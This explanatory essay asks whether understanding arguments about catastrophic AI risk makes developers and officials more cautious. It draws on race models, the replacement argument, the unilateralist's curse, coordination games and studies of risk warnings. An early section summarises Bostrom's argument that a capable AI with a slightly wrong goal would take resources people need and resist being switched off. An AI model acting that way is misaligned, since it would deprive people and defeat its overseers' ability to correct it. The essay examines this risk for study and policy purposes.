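# Does understanding catastrophic risk arguments make decision-makers more cautious?

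## What it means to understand a risk and to act cautiously

A catastrophic risk argument gives reasons to think that an activity could kill or permanently disempower very large numbers of people. Scientists and writers have made such arguments about nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They usually hope that decision-makers who understand the danger will hold back. Research on whether this happens comes from fields including psychology, medicine and the history of engineering, and most of it is not about AI.

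AI is the most awkward case, though, because several of the companies that build the most capable systems were co-founded by people who had said publicly that such systems might end humanity. In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, as Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, Altman told a conference that AI would most likely bring about the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". He co-founded OpenAI within months. Elon Musk, another of its founders, had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", as quoted in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* quotes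 a 2017 interview in which Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, discussed the fear that AI could destroy humanity and could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen.

The argument they had heard goes roughly like this. Engineers may one day build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including designing better systems. Developers train a system towards some goal, but nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, or how to check which goal the system has learned. Altman had noticed as a student that programs often hit their targets in ways no one predicted. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to take things people need and to resist being switched off, even if it had no hostility towards them. If it were also better than people at strategy,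 they might not get a second chance to correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument in the book *Superintelligence*, which Altman recommended. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised the book as claiming that this danger is greater than that of any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons.

### From hearing an argument to lowering a risk

An argument about a risk makes people safer only if someone hears it, understands it, believes it, intends to act on it and does so, and the action lowers the risk.

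Understanding a risk argument here means being able to state it correctly, whether or not one believes it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had debated the argument for catastrophic AI risk with its defenders for years and in 2023 still called the problem "ridiculously overblown", according to quotations that AI Impacts gathered. People can also understand an argument and come to believe it only later. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, discussed loss-of-control scenarios in 2018 and judged them unrealistic, but by May 2023 he was saying that experts' disagreement was itself a reason for people to protect themselves.

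Researchers who study disaster warnings use a similar sequence. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) includes a stage called personalising, in which people decide whether the danger applies to them. It also describes how nearly everyone, whatever the hazard, delays while they look for more information and check what they have heard.

Giving people safety information and equipment does not always lead them to act. Between July 1997 and January 1998, a programme in two inner London boroughs gave away 20,050 smoke alarms, mostly in poor neighbourhoods, with batteries, fittings and fire safety brochures in English, Bengali and other languages. It also offered free installation, which 8% of recipients accepted. *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms* (DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) compared these neighbourhoods with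 similar ones that got nothing. When researchers visited a sample of council homes 12 to 18 months later, they found installed alarms in 30% of homes in the giveaway areas and 32% in the others. They found working alarms in 16% and 17% respectively, and fire injuries did not fall.

DiGuiseppi and colleagues did not establish why households ended up without a working alarm, but they suggested language, landlords, missing tools and nuisance alarms as likely reasons. Households could have stopped at different stages. One tenant might be at work when the team knocks and never hear about the scheme. Another might take an alarm but be unable to read the brochure. A third might read it but doubt that a fire will ever start in a building that hasn't had one in thirty years. A fourth might be convinced of the risk but never decide to install the alarm, expecting the landlord to object to holes in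 the ceiling. A fifth might intend to install it but have no drill. A sixth might fit it next to the cooker and remove the battery after too many false alarms. In US home fires where an alarm failed to operate, 43% of the failed alarms had missing or disconnected batteries, according to Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*.

So a campaign can succeed at the first step of the chain without changing the final outcome. *Community Fire Risk Reduction* (2023) evaluated a Canadian fire safety programme that reached some 120,000 households over 12 years. It similarly found that information packs and door hangers had no visible effect on fire rates. Visits from firefighters did better, with fires falling in one phase by 64% among the households they visited, against about 15% in a comparison group.

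The London tenants may not have known or believed much about fire, but most drivers recognise the danger of texting. Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, surveyed 2,699 US drivers, and 93% rated texting or emailing at the wheel as very or extremely dangerous. Yet 28% had texted while driving. Even if the remaining 7% had all texted, at least a fifth of the drivers must have texted despite rating it this dangerous. Part of the explanation may be that drivers don't personalise the risk, since 78% believed that they drove more safely than other people. The last link, from acting to being safer, is also uncertain here, because a driver who pays for a hands-free kit may be no safer. Most of these drivers (61%) used hands-free phones, and only 20% saw much danger in that. The European Road Safety Observatory's *Cell phone use while driving* (2018) concludes that phone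 calls distract drivers harmfully whether or not they hold the phone, although studies of real driving do not all agree.

The intention-behaviour gap is psychologists' term for the difference between what people say they will do and what they then do. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports that across 422 studies, people's intentions correlated with their later behaviour at 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This shows that people who intend to exercise, for example, tend to exercise, but not that changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. In experiments that set out to change intentions, a medium-to-large change in intentions produced a smaller change in behaviour (d = 0.36).

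The letter d stands for an effect size, a way of putting results from different studies on one scale:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around their average. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means that the average person in the changed group scores higher than about 64% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups differ, but they still mostly overlap. The effect is also an average over many people, so it is a limited guide to what a handful of executives will do.

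According to *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022), strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones, are harder to change, and bias how people take in information about the behaviour. Someone already set on building advanced AI is therefore harder to sway with an argument than someone who has yet to choose a career.

### Caution has to cost something

Caution here means observable conduct that gives up something of value to lower a risk. Examples include delaying or withdrawing a product, spending money on safety, and accepting limits that outsiders can enforce. A company that postpones a launch because it is short of chips is not acting cautiously in this sense, since its aim is not to lower a risk.

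International relations scholars have a related idea, the costly signal. In a 2023 brief for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner define it as a statement or action whose sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for backing down. They sort such signals by when the sender bears the cost. A government or company can tie its hands with a public promise, though this counts only if someone will penalise it for breaking the promise. It can also spend money at the outset, for example on testing facilities, commit to later costs, such as continuing verification, or spend up front on something that may earn the money back, such as AI models that are easier to interpret.

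Most warnings about AI fail that test. In the June 2015 interview, Altman also said that a president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, but that money would not have been his own. Musk gave $10 million of his own money to study the danger, which does count as caution, though a modest amount of it for a billionaire.

Signatures are hard to interpret for the same reason. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in a little over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign statement. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), written by the originator of the group's strategy, presented this as strong evidence of success. A commenter replied that only 35 of the signatories sat in the 650-member House of Commons. A separate motion critical of AI had collected 33 signatures there,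 and the commenter concluded that a fair number of members dislike AI and that 35 signatures are not hard to get. The commenter also looked up five of the 35 at random and found that one had spoken about superintelligence. The originator pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Another reader would count only laws that stop companies from making a lot of money, which seems about right, because lawmakers make enemies by voting for such laws but mostly not by signing a statement.

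A public declaration can even make action less likely. Sheeran and Webb cite experiments on intentions that serve a person's self-image, such as the wish to be a certain kind of professional. Participants were less likely to carry out these intentions when other people took notice of them, apparently because they already felt like the person they wanted to be. Nobody has shown that this happens to executives who sign letters about extinction, but the experiments are a reason not to treat signing as a first step toward acting cautiously.

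Job titles have a similar weakness as evidence of caution. Appointing a head of safety costs a company a salary, but how much caution that shows depends on what the person has the power to stop. A company that lets its head of safety delay a release, rather than only advise on it, gives up some control over its own schedule.

### Three possible answers

ControlAI holds that understanding produces caution. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out its strategy, which is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators to civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a stance. Its staff argue in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) that the main obstacle is lack of awareness. They have met lawmakers more than 300 times, and no one had ever explained the risk of extinction to most of those lawmakers.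 In the group's experience, one honest conversation is often enough. Its staff also think the politics are unusually favourable, because almost nobody wants to die and so no large constituency is on the other side.

Others expect understanding to change little, because people who learn the argument go on doing what their jobs, skills and habits already had them doing. In the discussion under that same post, a defender of ControlAI's plan took this view of the AI founders, arguing that Altman was a career entrepreneur and started a company, and Amodei was an AI researcher and went on researching AI, as one would expect from inertia. This view doesn't require the founders to be hypocrites, since they may sincerely believe that if they abstained, someone less careful would do the same work.

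The most pessimistic answer is that understanding makes matters worse. An argument that AI could overpower everyone also implies that AI is powerful, and some listeners will mainly notice the power. One of ControlAI's critics in the discussion maintained that raising awareness had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments would race to build AI once they saw it as a potential superweapon. When someone offered the control of atomic weapons as a hopeful precedent, another reader replied that politics had also been very effective at creating them. The critic proposed building a mass movement strong enough to overrule the people at the top, rather than keeping the public ignorant or briefing leaders and hoping they would act well.

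Each of these views can be true of different people, so they conflict less than they appear to. The defender who attributed the founders' conduct to inertia still expected democratic institutions to respond cautiously, because so many people are involved in each decision. The critic doubted that politicians, whose job is to get power, would behave better than entrepreneurs.

### Separating what people learned from who they were

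To choose between these answers, we need to know what people would have done if they had never encountered the argument. Comparing people who understand a risk with people who don't isn't enough, because the two groups may have differed from the start, a problem researchers call selection.

Economics students are a good example of people who already differed from others before their training began. Many economists believed that training in economics makes people selfish. Every semester, the University of Zurich asked each student for voluntary gifts of 7 and 5 Swiss francs to two funds for fellow students. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, examined nearly 97,000 of these decisions and found that economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students. This seemed to support the belief, but new economics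 students also gave less often, at 68.0% compared with 72.8%, when they made their first choice before attending any lectures. About two-thirds of the difference therefore existed before they were taught any economics. The gap was wider among older students, which Frey and Meier attributed largely to less generous students choosing business economics over political economics.

Selection effects can bias studies of people who work on AI in either direction. If the staff of a safety-minded company behave carefully, the company may have taught them to, or careful people may have applied for the jobs. Among founders, the bias probably runs the other way. Suppose a hundred people with the talent and money to start an AI company read Bostrom's book, and ninety-five never start one and five do. Anyone who studies only the five will conclude that the argument failed or backfired, even if it deterred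 dozens of the others. The five could be the readers it influenced least. Counting the ninety-five wouldn't settle the matter either, since most of them might never have started a company even if they hadn't read the book.

The best remedy is to assign the information or the help at random. In the London trial, the researchers matched neighbourhoods in pairs, and an independent statistician used random numbers to pick which one in each pair would get the alarms. An earlier giveaway in Oklahoma City was not randomised. Serious fire injuries there fell by about 80%, but DiGuiseppi and colleagues suspect that part of the drop was a return to normal after an unusually bad spell.

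Researchers can't randomly assign people to run an AI company or a nuclear programme. The next best thing is a natural experiment, in which a rule change or an accident of timing, rather than a researcher, exposes similar people to different conditions. For instance, if a medical school makes an ethics course compulsory, students who enrolled just before and just after the change will be much alike except that the later ones took the course, and a researcher can compare how they go on to practise. Frey and Meier use the term more loosely to describe their study. The university's forms recorded real gifts in an ordinary setting, but the students picked their own subjects, so the study relies heavily on the giving decisions they made before their first lecture to show whether the groups already differed.

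## Why someone who accepts the argument might still go ahead

Someone who accepts a catastrophic risk argument may have rational grounds for going ahead anyway, especially if other people are doing the same work. Economists and philosophers have studied this with simple mathematical models that leave out most of what makes real people inconsistent, such as habit and wishful thinking. The models therefore show how much of the gap between belief and caution could remain without those influences.

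### A race between teams that know the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

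A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity runs from 0, for a team that doesn't mind who wins, to 1, for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams in the model skimp on safety even though they all fully understand the risk and none expects to escape a disaster if one happens.

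To see why, imagine a team that doesn't know how capable anyone is, itself included. If it cuts its precautions slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win. It also makes a disaster slightly more likely, but only in the cases where it wins, since otherwise the winner's precautions are the ones that matter. With two teams, that cost applies half the time. With five it applies a fifth of the time, so each team has less reason to hold back. The teams settle where the gain from a further cut equals the cost:

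safety = capability range ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. The capability range is the gap between the weakest and the strongest team that could exist. When it is wide, skill mostly decides the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little. If the range is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams would take full precautions, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

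Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more about each other. With the same range and enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows about capabilities | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More information raises the danger because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut precautions until the rival would gain nothing by cutting its own. If the leader is ahead by only 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. It still goes ahead because a 10% chance of winning safely is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it when enmity is 1.

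One exception is that adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. But in every case the race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own.

In this model, not knowing who is ahead helps the teams. They already know how dangerous AI is, so a campaigner who explained the danger to them would change nothing. Persuading them that a rival's success would be tolerable would lower their enmity and make them more careful. The model is crude, though, because teams choose once and can't negotiate or decline to build.

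A warning about danger can also reveal who is ahead. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a company that finds proof that its own AI has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish it. Advanced projects produce such findings more often, so a rival that fully believes the warning may still conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Companies with the most valuable leads are therefore less likely to publish. If a company's only reward for publishing is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, it will publish only when the help to defenders outweighs the extra racing, so its warnings still reduce risk overall. Ding found that this may no longer hold if someone else pays companies to report.

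In another model, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a company that can either deploy a risky system or let a rival deploy one that is equally risky. A catastrophe would hurt both companies whoever caused it, so the expected harm is the same either way. The decision therefore depends only on the prize and the cost of building.

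This holds only if the rival will deploy regardless of what the company does. Tan assumes it will, because the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. How far the result applies to real companies depends on whether someone else would build the same thing.

### The replacement argument as arithmetic

The replacement argument is the claim that abstaining achieves nothing because someone less careful will do the same thing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay critical of this reasoning, describes its usual form as the claim that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Several founders of AI companies have used versions of it to explain their decisions.

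The argument can be right or wrong depending on the numbers. The ones below are an illustration, not estimates. Let r be the chance of catastrophe if the existing companies lead the field, and s the chance if a newcomer leads. Let w be the newcomer's chance of leading, and d the risk that its entry adds by making everyone hurry (this d has nothing to do with effect sizes). If the newcomer stays out, the risk is r. If it enters, the risk is

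w × s + (1 − w) × r + d

which is lower than r only if w(r − s) is greater than d.

Suppose r is 20%, s is 10% and w is 0.3. The newcomer's greater care then lowers the risk by 0.3 × 10, or 3 percentage points. If the faster race adds 5 points, entering raises the total risk from 20% to 22%.

Now suppose the newcomer believes it has a 50% chance of leading and that its own risk would be only 5%. It calculates a benefit of 0.5 × 15, or 7.5 points, and enters, expecting to lower the overall risk to 17.5%. The newcomer and its critics can agree about how dangerous the other companies are and how much harm a faster race would do, and disagree only about the newcomer itself.

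The newcomer may judge its own safety no better than the American drivers, most of whom thought they drove more safely than other people. A company may also become less careful because it has appointed people to look after risk, an effect known as organisational licensing. If five newcomers each believe they have a 50% chance of leading, they can't all be right, because their true chances average at most 20%. At w = 0.2, even a newcomer whose own risk really is 5% reduces the overall risk by only 3 points, less than the 5 points it adds by speeding up the race.

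A more frightening argument can strengthen the case for entering. If the danger doubles, so that r is 40% and s is 20%, and w stays at 0.3, the benefit of the newcomer's care doubles to 6 points, which exceeds the 5 points of harm. A newcomer that should have stayed out at 20% risk should therefore enter at 40%, although it is no more careful relative to its rivals than before. Tan derives the same effect formally and calls it the "saviour premium", which is the harm a catastrophe would do multiplied by the company's estimate of how much more likely it is than its rival to build AI safely. This is perhaps the clearest way understanding the argument could make matters worse, and it doesn't require greed or bad faith.

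The effect depends on d staying at 5 points while everything else doubles. But if AI is twice as dangerous, a rushed race may be twice as dangerous too, in which case d is 10 and the newcomer should stay out as before.

The case for entering also depends on the newcomer being substantially safer than its rivals. If r is 40% and s is 38%, the benefit is only 0.6 points, and almost any harm from entering would outweigh it. Grace (2022) objects in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that a victory for the more safety-minded team is futile if that team doesn't know how to make its AI safe enough for people to survive. The usual argument for catastrophic AI risk implies that nobody knows how to do this yet, so a founder who enters because of that argument has to believe their company will be an exception, or at least will come closer than the others.

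The arithmetic also compares entering the race only with doing nothing. Someone with the talent to start an AI company could instead do safety research that every company can use. Grace built a spreadsheet model of a race against an opponent who spends nothing on safety. In one version, AI that its makers fail to align with human goals has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent would make somewhat worse use of winning, and half the value of the player's safety work carries over to the opponent. Putting everything into safety cuts the player's chance of winning from 50% to zero, but it is still the best choice because it makes the opponent's AI much safer. Racing is better under other plausible numbers, and Grace concludes only that the answer isn't obvious.

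### One optimist is enough

So far the newcomer's mistakes have looked like vanity or self-interest. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that groups can go wrong even if every member is unbiased and cares only about the common good.

Suppose that starting another AI company would do more harm than good, and that five people could each start one. Each honestly estimates the effects and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the company would help. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With twenty people, it is about 88%.

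If each of N people has an independent chance p of mistakenly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Averaging many people's estimates usually improves accuracy, but here the most optimistic person decides what happens, and that person's estimate gets worse as the group grows. Their example is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and it took only one person who expected little harm.

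People who spread a risk argument can therefore make nearly every listener more cautious and still reach one who decides to build, and that listener's response may matter most. The argument need not have distorted that person's judgement, since theirs may just be the least accurate of many honest estimates.

The 41% figure assumes independence. AI founders often know each other and have read the same books, so their errors probably overlap. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone entered would be only 10%. But once one person enters, the others have a stronger replacement argument, because the careless rival they feared now exists.

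People who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that before acting, a person should ask how good the idea would be if everyone else in the same position had rejected it. In their example, if two people could act, each should go ahead only if they estimate the benefit to be at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Most risk arguments don't provide the kind of understanding needed to make this correction. A founder could know in detail how AI might kill people and never have considered why so many equally informed people chose not to start a company.

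*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes this correction, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the rule of deferring to others. The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block something good. If a treaty to slow AI needs the approval of five governments, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing.

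### How shared fear can make agreement possible

In other models, understanding the risk can do more to encourage caution. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, treats safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by cutting corners. It predicts more cooperation when companies trust each other, gain more from mutual caution, lose more if everyone is careless, gain less from cheating, and lose less when a rival cheats. A convincing risk argument mainly increases the loss a company expects if everyone is careless, and that can be enough to change what a rational company does.

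Grace shows how with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a dangerous AI, at a cost of 1. If either builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 from the other. The average results for one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

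Each player does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. As *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, it has two stable outcomes, and both hunters prefer the stag if each can be sure of the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

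With Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, copy the rival if it is between 45% and 90%, and never build if it is above 90%. Convincing a player that the risk is 30% rather than 10% would therefore not change what they should do. In the middle range, the higher the risk, the less confident a player needs to be that the rival will hold back. At a 50% risk, a player should hold back only if more than 80% sure that the rival will too, while at 75%, being more than 20% sure is enough. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and they treat losing to a rival as just as bad as extinction, which favours building. Someone who thought losing was less bad than that would hold back at lower levels of risk.

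In the extreme case, people who agree that something is against their interest can avoid it without a treaty. Grace's example is that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including human cloning, which countries have largely avoided without an explicit agreement. But human cloning never offered the prospect of profits like those AI companies hope for, so it is better evidence that restraint is possible than that it is likely with AI.

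*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more realistic model, where two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, racing is the only outcome. When it is moderate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. When it is high, it no longer makes sense for either firm to race at full speed whatever happens. These firms care only about their own profits, so even a selfish company could become more cautious on learning that the risk is high.

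Transparency helps in this model, although it hurt in *Racing to the Precipice*. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to cheat on a slowdown. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more afraid of losing. The firms in this model can change course later, so they can use the same information to check that a rival has slowed down.

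Someone who accepts the argument might also go ahead because they don't trust competitors to stop. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was willing to support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model two firms that each suspect the other might never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster is certain, even if both would gladly have stopped together. So two executives may need not only to understand the risk but also to believe that the other does, which is a reason to explain it to them together.

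How far these results apply to AI is disputed. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from AI pursuing the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that this describes the time before a race begins, when a rival's choice is still open. In the model of competing states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a pause is easier to sustain when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. Risk arguments usually try to convince people that it is possible, so they may make winning look more achievable while also making losing control look worse.

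### What people would do if these theories were right

If the race model is right, people's caution should depend on how close their rivals are, and not much on how well they understand the danger. A company with a comfortable lead would spend time on precautions, then drop them when a competitor caught up. This matches the results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants' choices between safe and unsafe development followed the state of the race rather than the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. But the participants faced only the dangers of a laboratory game, and people might respond more to the risk of dying.

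If people act on the replacement argument, some of the most worried will enter the field and claim to be safer than their competitors. Greedy people might make the same claim, so a founder's response to rules that bind everyone is a more useful sign of motive. Someone who builds AI only because others would do it less safely should welcome a well-enforced limit on the whole industry, since it removes their reason for building. A founder who opposes every such limit probably has other motives, although objecting to one badly designed law is weak evidence of that.

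If the unilateralist's curse were at work, a large majority of the people who heard the argument would stay away, and a few unusually optimistic ones would go ahead.

If the cooperative models are right, we should expect companies to rarely stop alone but often offer to stop together. We should also expect them to pay for ways to check on each other, because a company risks almost nothing by making an offer that nobody can verify. They should become more willing to hold back as their estimate of the risk rises, at least once it passes some threshold.

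All of these theories rely on rivals, or on other people who could do the same thing. A doctor deciding whether to wash their hands isn't competing with anyone. If understanding a risk doesn't change behaviour even in cases like that, competition can't be the whole explanation.

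## Experiments with risk warnings, decision training and briefings for officials

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on private choices that involve no competitor, such as whether to get a flu vaccine. Typically they give some people an alarming message about a risk, give others a milder message or none, and compare what the two groups intend or do.

### Successful warnings and ordinary ones

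In *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014), Sheeran, Harris and Epton combined experiments that had raised people's risk appraisals. They defined risk appraisal broadly, as a person's sense of how likely and how severe a harm would be, how afraid they felt, and how bad they expected to feel if it occurred. Across 217 tests, people whose risk appraisal had gone up intended to protect themselves more than the comparison group did (d = 0.31). Across 93 tests, they also did more to protect themselves (d = 0.23), with the average person acting more protectively than about 59% of the comparison group.

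But Sheeran, Harris and Epton included an experiment only if its message had produced a statistically significant rise in risk appraisal. This made sense because they wanted to know what people do once they see a risk as greater. A campaigner, however, can't know in advance whether a warning will raise risk appraisal. If half of all warnings did so, and the other half changed neither what people think nor what they do, the average effect of issuing a warning would be about 0.12 rather than 0.23.

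Keeping only the successful experiments can also exaggerate how well the warnings worked. In a small experiment, the warned group may by chance include more people who were already worried and might have been readier to act anyway.

Parsons, Newby and French (2018), in *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, reviewed vaccination messages without this filter. From more than 10,000 search results they found 18 randomised trials that met their criteria, and they could combine the results of 16. They included trials whether or not the message had changed anyone's sense of risk. They also quote the averages that Sheeran, Harris and Epton had found for vaccination alone, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

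| Effect size (d) | Only trials that raised risk appraisal | Trials with any risk message |
|---|---|---|
| Intending to get vaccinated | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Getting vaccinated | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Neither figure in the right-hand column differs significantly from zero. The messages had only a small effect on risk appraisal (d = 0.16). People came to think they were somewhat more likely to catch the disease, but not that it was more serious. Many of these warnings therefore seem to have failed to change how people saw the risk, a step that comes before any action such as booking an appointment.

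The trials are too weak to show that warnings have no effect, though. Data on whether people got vaccinated covered only nine of the messages and about 2,000 participants, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.43. That range includes the 0.33 in the other column, as well as a moderately harmful effect. Parsons and colleagues rated 15 of the 18 trials at high risk of bias, often because the published reports didn't clearly explain how researchers assigned people to groups. In six trials the comparison group also received information about the health consequences, which would make a useful message look less useful. The comparison is a reason to expect a smaller effect from a typical warning than from a successful one, but it can't establish how much smaller.

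Parsons and colleagues also compared ways of delivering the message, which matters for campaigners such as ControlAI, whose staff believe that one honest conversation is often enough. Messages delivered in person lowered risk appraisal (d = −0.25), while other messages raised it (d = 0.26). One suggested explanation is that some medical staff soften the message because they want patients to make up their own minds. Yet in the two trials that measured vaccination after an in-person message, the effect was positive (d = 0.59). The drop in risk appraisal comes from only three trials, so both findings are weak evidence. The visits from Canadian firefighters are better evidence that a conversation can achieve more than a leaflet, but the firefighters could also help on the spot.

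### Fear, and something to do about it

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by stressing the harm that will come to them if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, 2015) combined results from 127 papers and 27,372 people. The experiments dated from 1962 to 2014 (University of Illinois, *There is something to fear*, 2015). Fear appeals had a positive average effect (d = 0.27) on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how much people's behaviour changed. Medical Xpress (2015) reported that many of the experiments compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, and that they didn't necessarily compare frightened people with calm ones. Researchers measured participants' fear in only 71 of the 248 groups they studied.

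Tannenbaum found that messages worked better when they depicted more fear, although psychologists have suspected since the 1950s that very frightening messages make people look away or find fault with the message. Messages also worked better when they presented the danger as both severe and personal. One leaflet, for instance, stated that one woman in fourteen gets breast cancer and added that the reader ran that risk too, while a milder version gave only the statistic.

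Tannenbaum found that frightening messages were more effective when they assured people that they could take the recommended action, or that the action would help. The results did not support the old concern that frightening people without telling them what to do makes them behave less safely. Dolores Albarracín, who supervised the research, told the University of Illinois that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. Earlier reviews had disagreed with each other, and at least one had found negative effects. Albarracín also described the effect of fear appeals as small, and thought that training people in the skills they need would usually work better.

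This is weak evidence against the view that understanding a catastrophic risk makes matters worse. In these experiments, a fear appeal backfires if, for example, a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung becomes less willing to quit. Pessimists about AI worry that some listeners will want the technology more once they learn how powerful it is. Experiments on disease and injury can hardly test that, because the harms they warn about offer the audience nothing to gain.

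Sheeran, Harris and Epton saw the largest effects when researchers raised risk appraisal and also convinced people that the precaution worked and that they could take it. The effect was 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behaviour. At those values, the average person in the warned group intends to take more care than about 84% of the comparison group, but takes more care than only about 67%. Warnings also had larger effects when researchers made the precaution less of a burden.

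By these standards, a warning is unlikely to work well on someone who runs an AI company. An executive who accepts the replacement argument believes that stopping wouldn't help, because a rival would build the same system anyway. They may also doubt that their investors or board would let them stop, and stopping would be very expensive. A more vivid account of how AI might kill everyone removes none of these obstacles. A credible way for rivals to stop together would make stopping more effective and less expensive, so these experiments give some reason to present one alongside the danger.

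Tannenbaum also found that fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than a repeated one, such as exercising. Holding back a technology is more like a repeated action, because a company that decides against training a dangerous system in March may face the same decision in June, when a competitor is closer to catching up.

### A game that trained students to doubt themselves

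People can also have all the facts about a danger and fail to connect them. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether a single training session could reduce this bias enough to change a risky decision.

The participants were graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The school offered students a free session to improve their "managerial decision-making ability", and all but two of 318 volunteered. The session was a video game that took 80 to 100 minutes. Players searched for a missing neighbour who was caught up in a fraud at the drug company where she worked, and made judgements prone to bias along the way. After each episode, experts in the game explained the biases, and players learned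 how biased their own choices had been and tried practice problems.

In one type of problem, a cake turned out well even though the cook had used honey instead of sugar, along with other unusual ingredients. A player who suspects the honey was responsible may want to bake another cake with honey. The game taught players to switch back to sugar and keep everything else the same, since that is the test that could prove them wrong.

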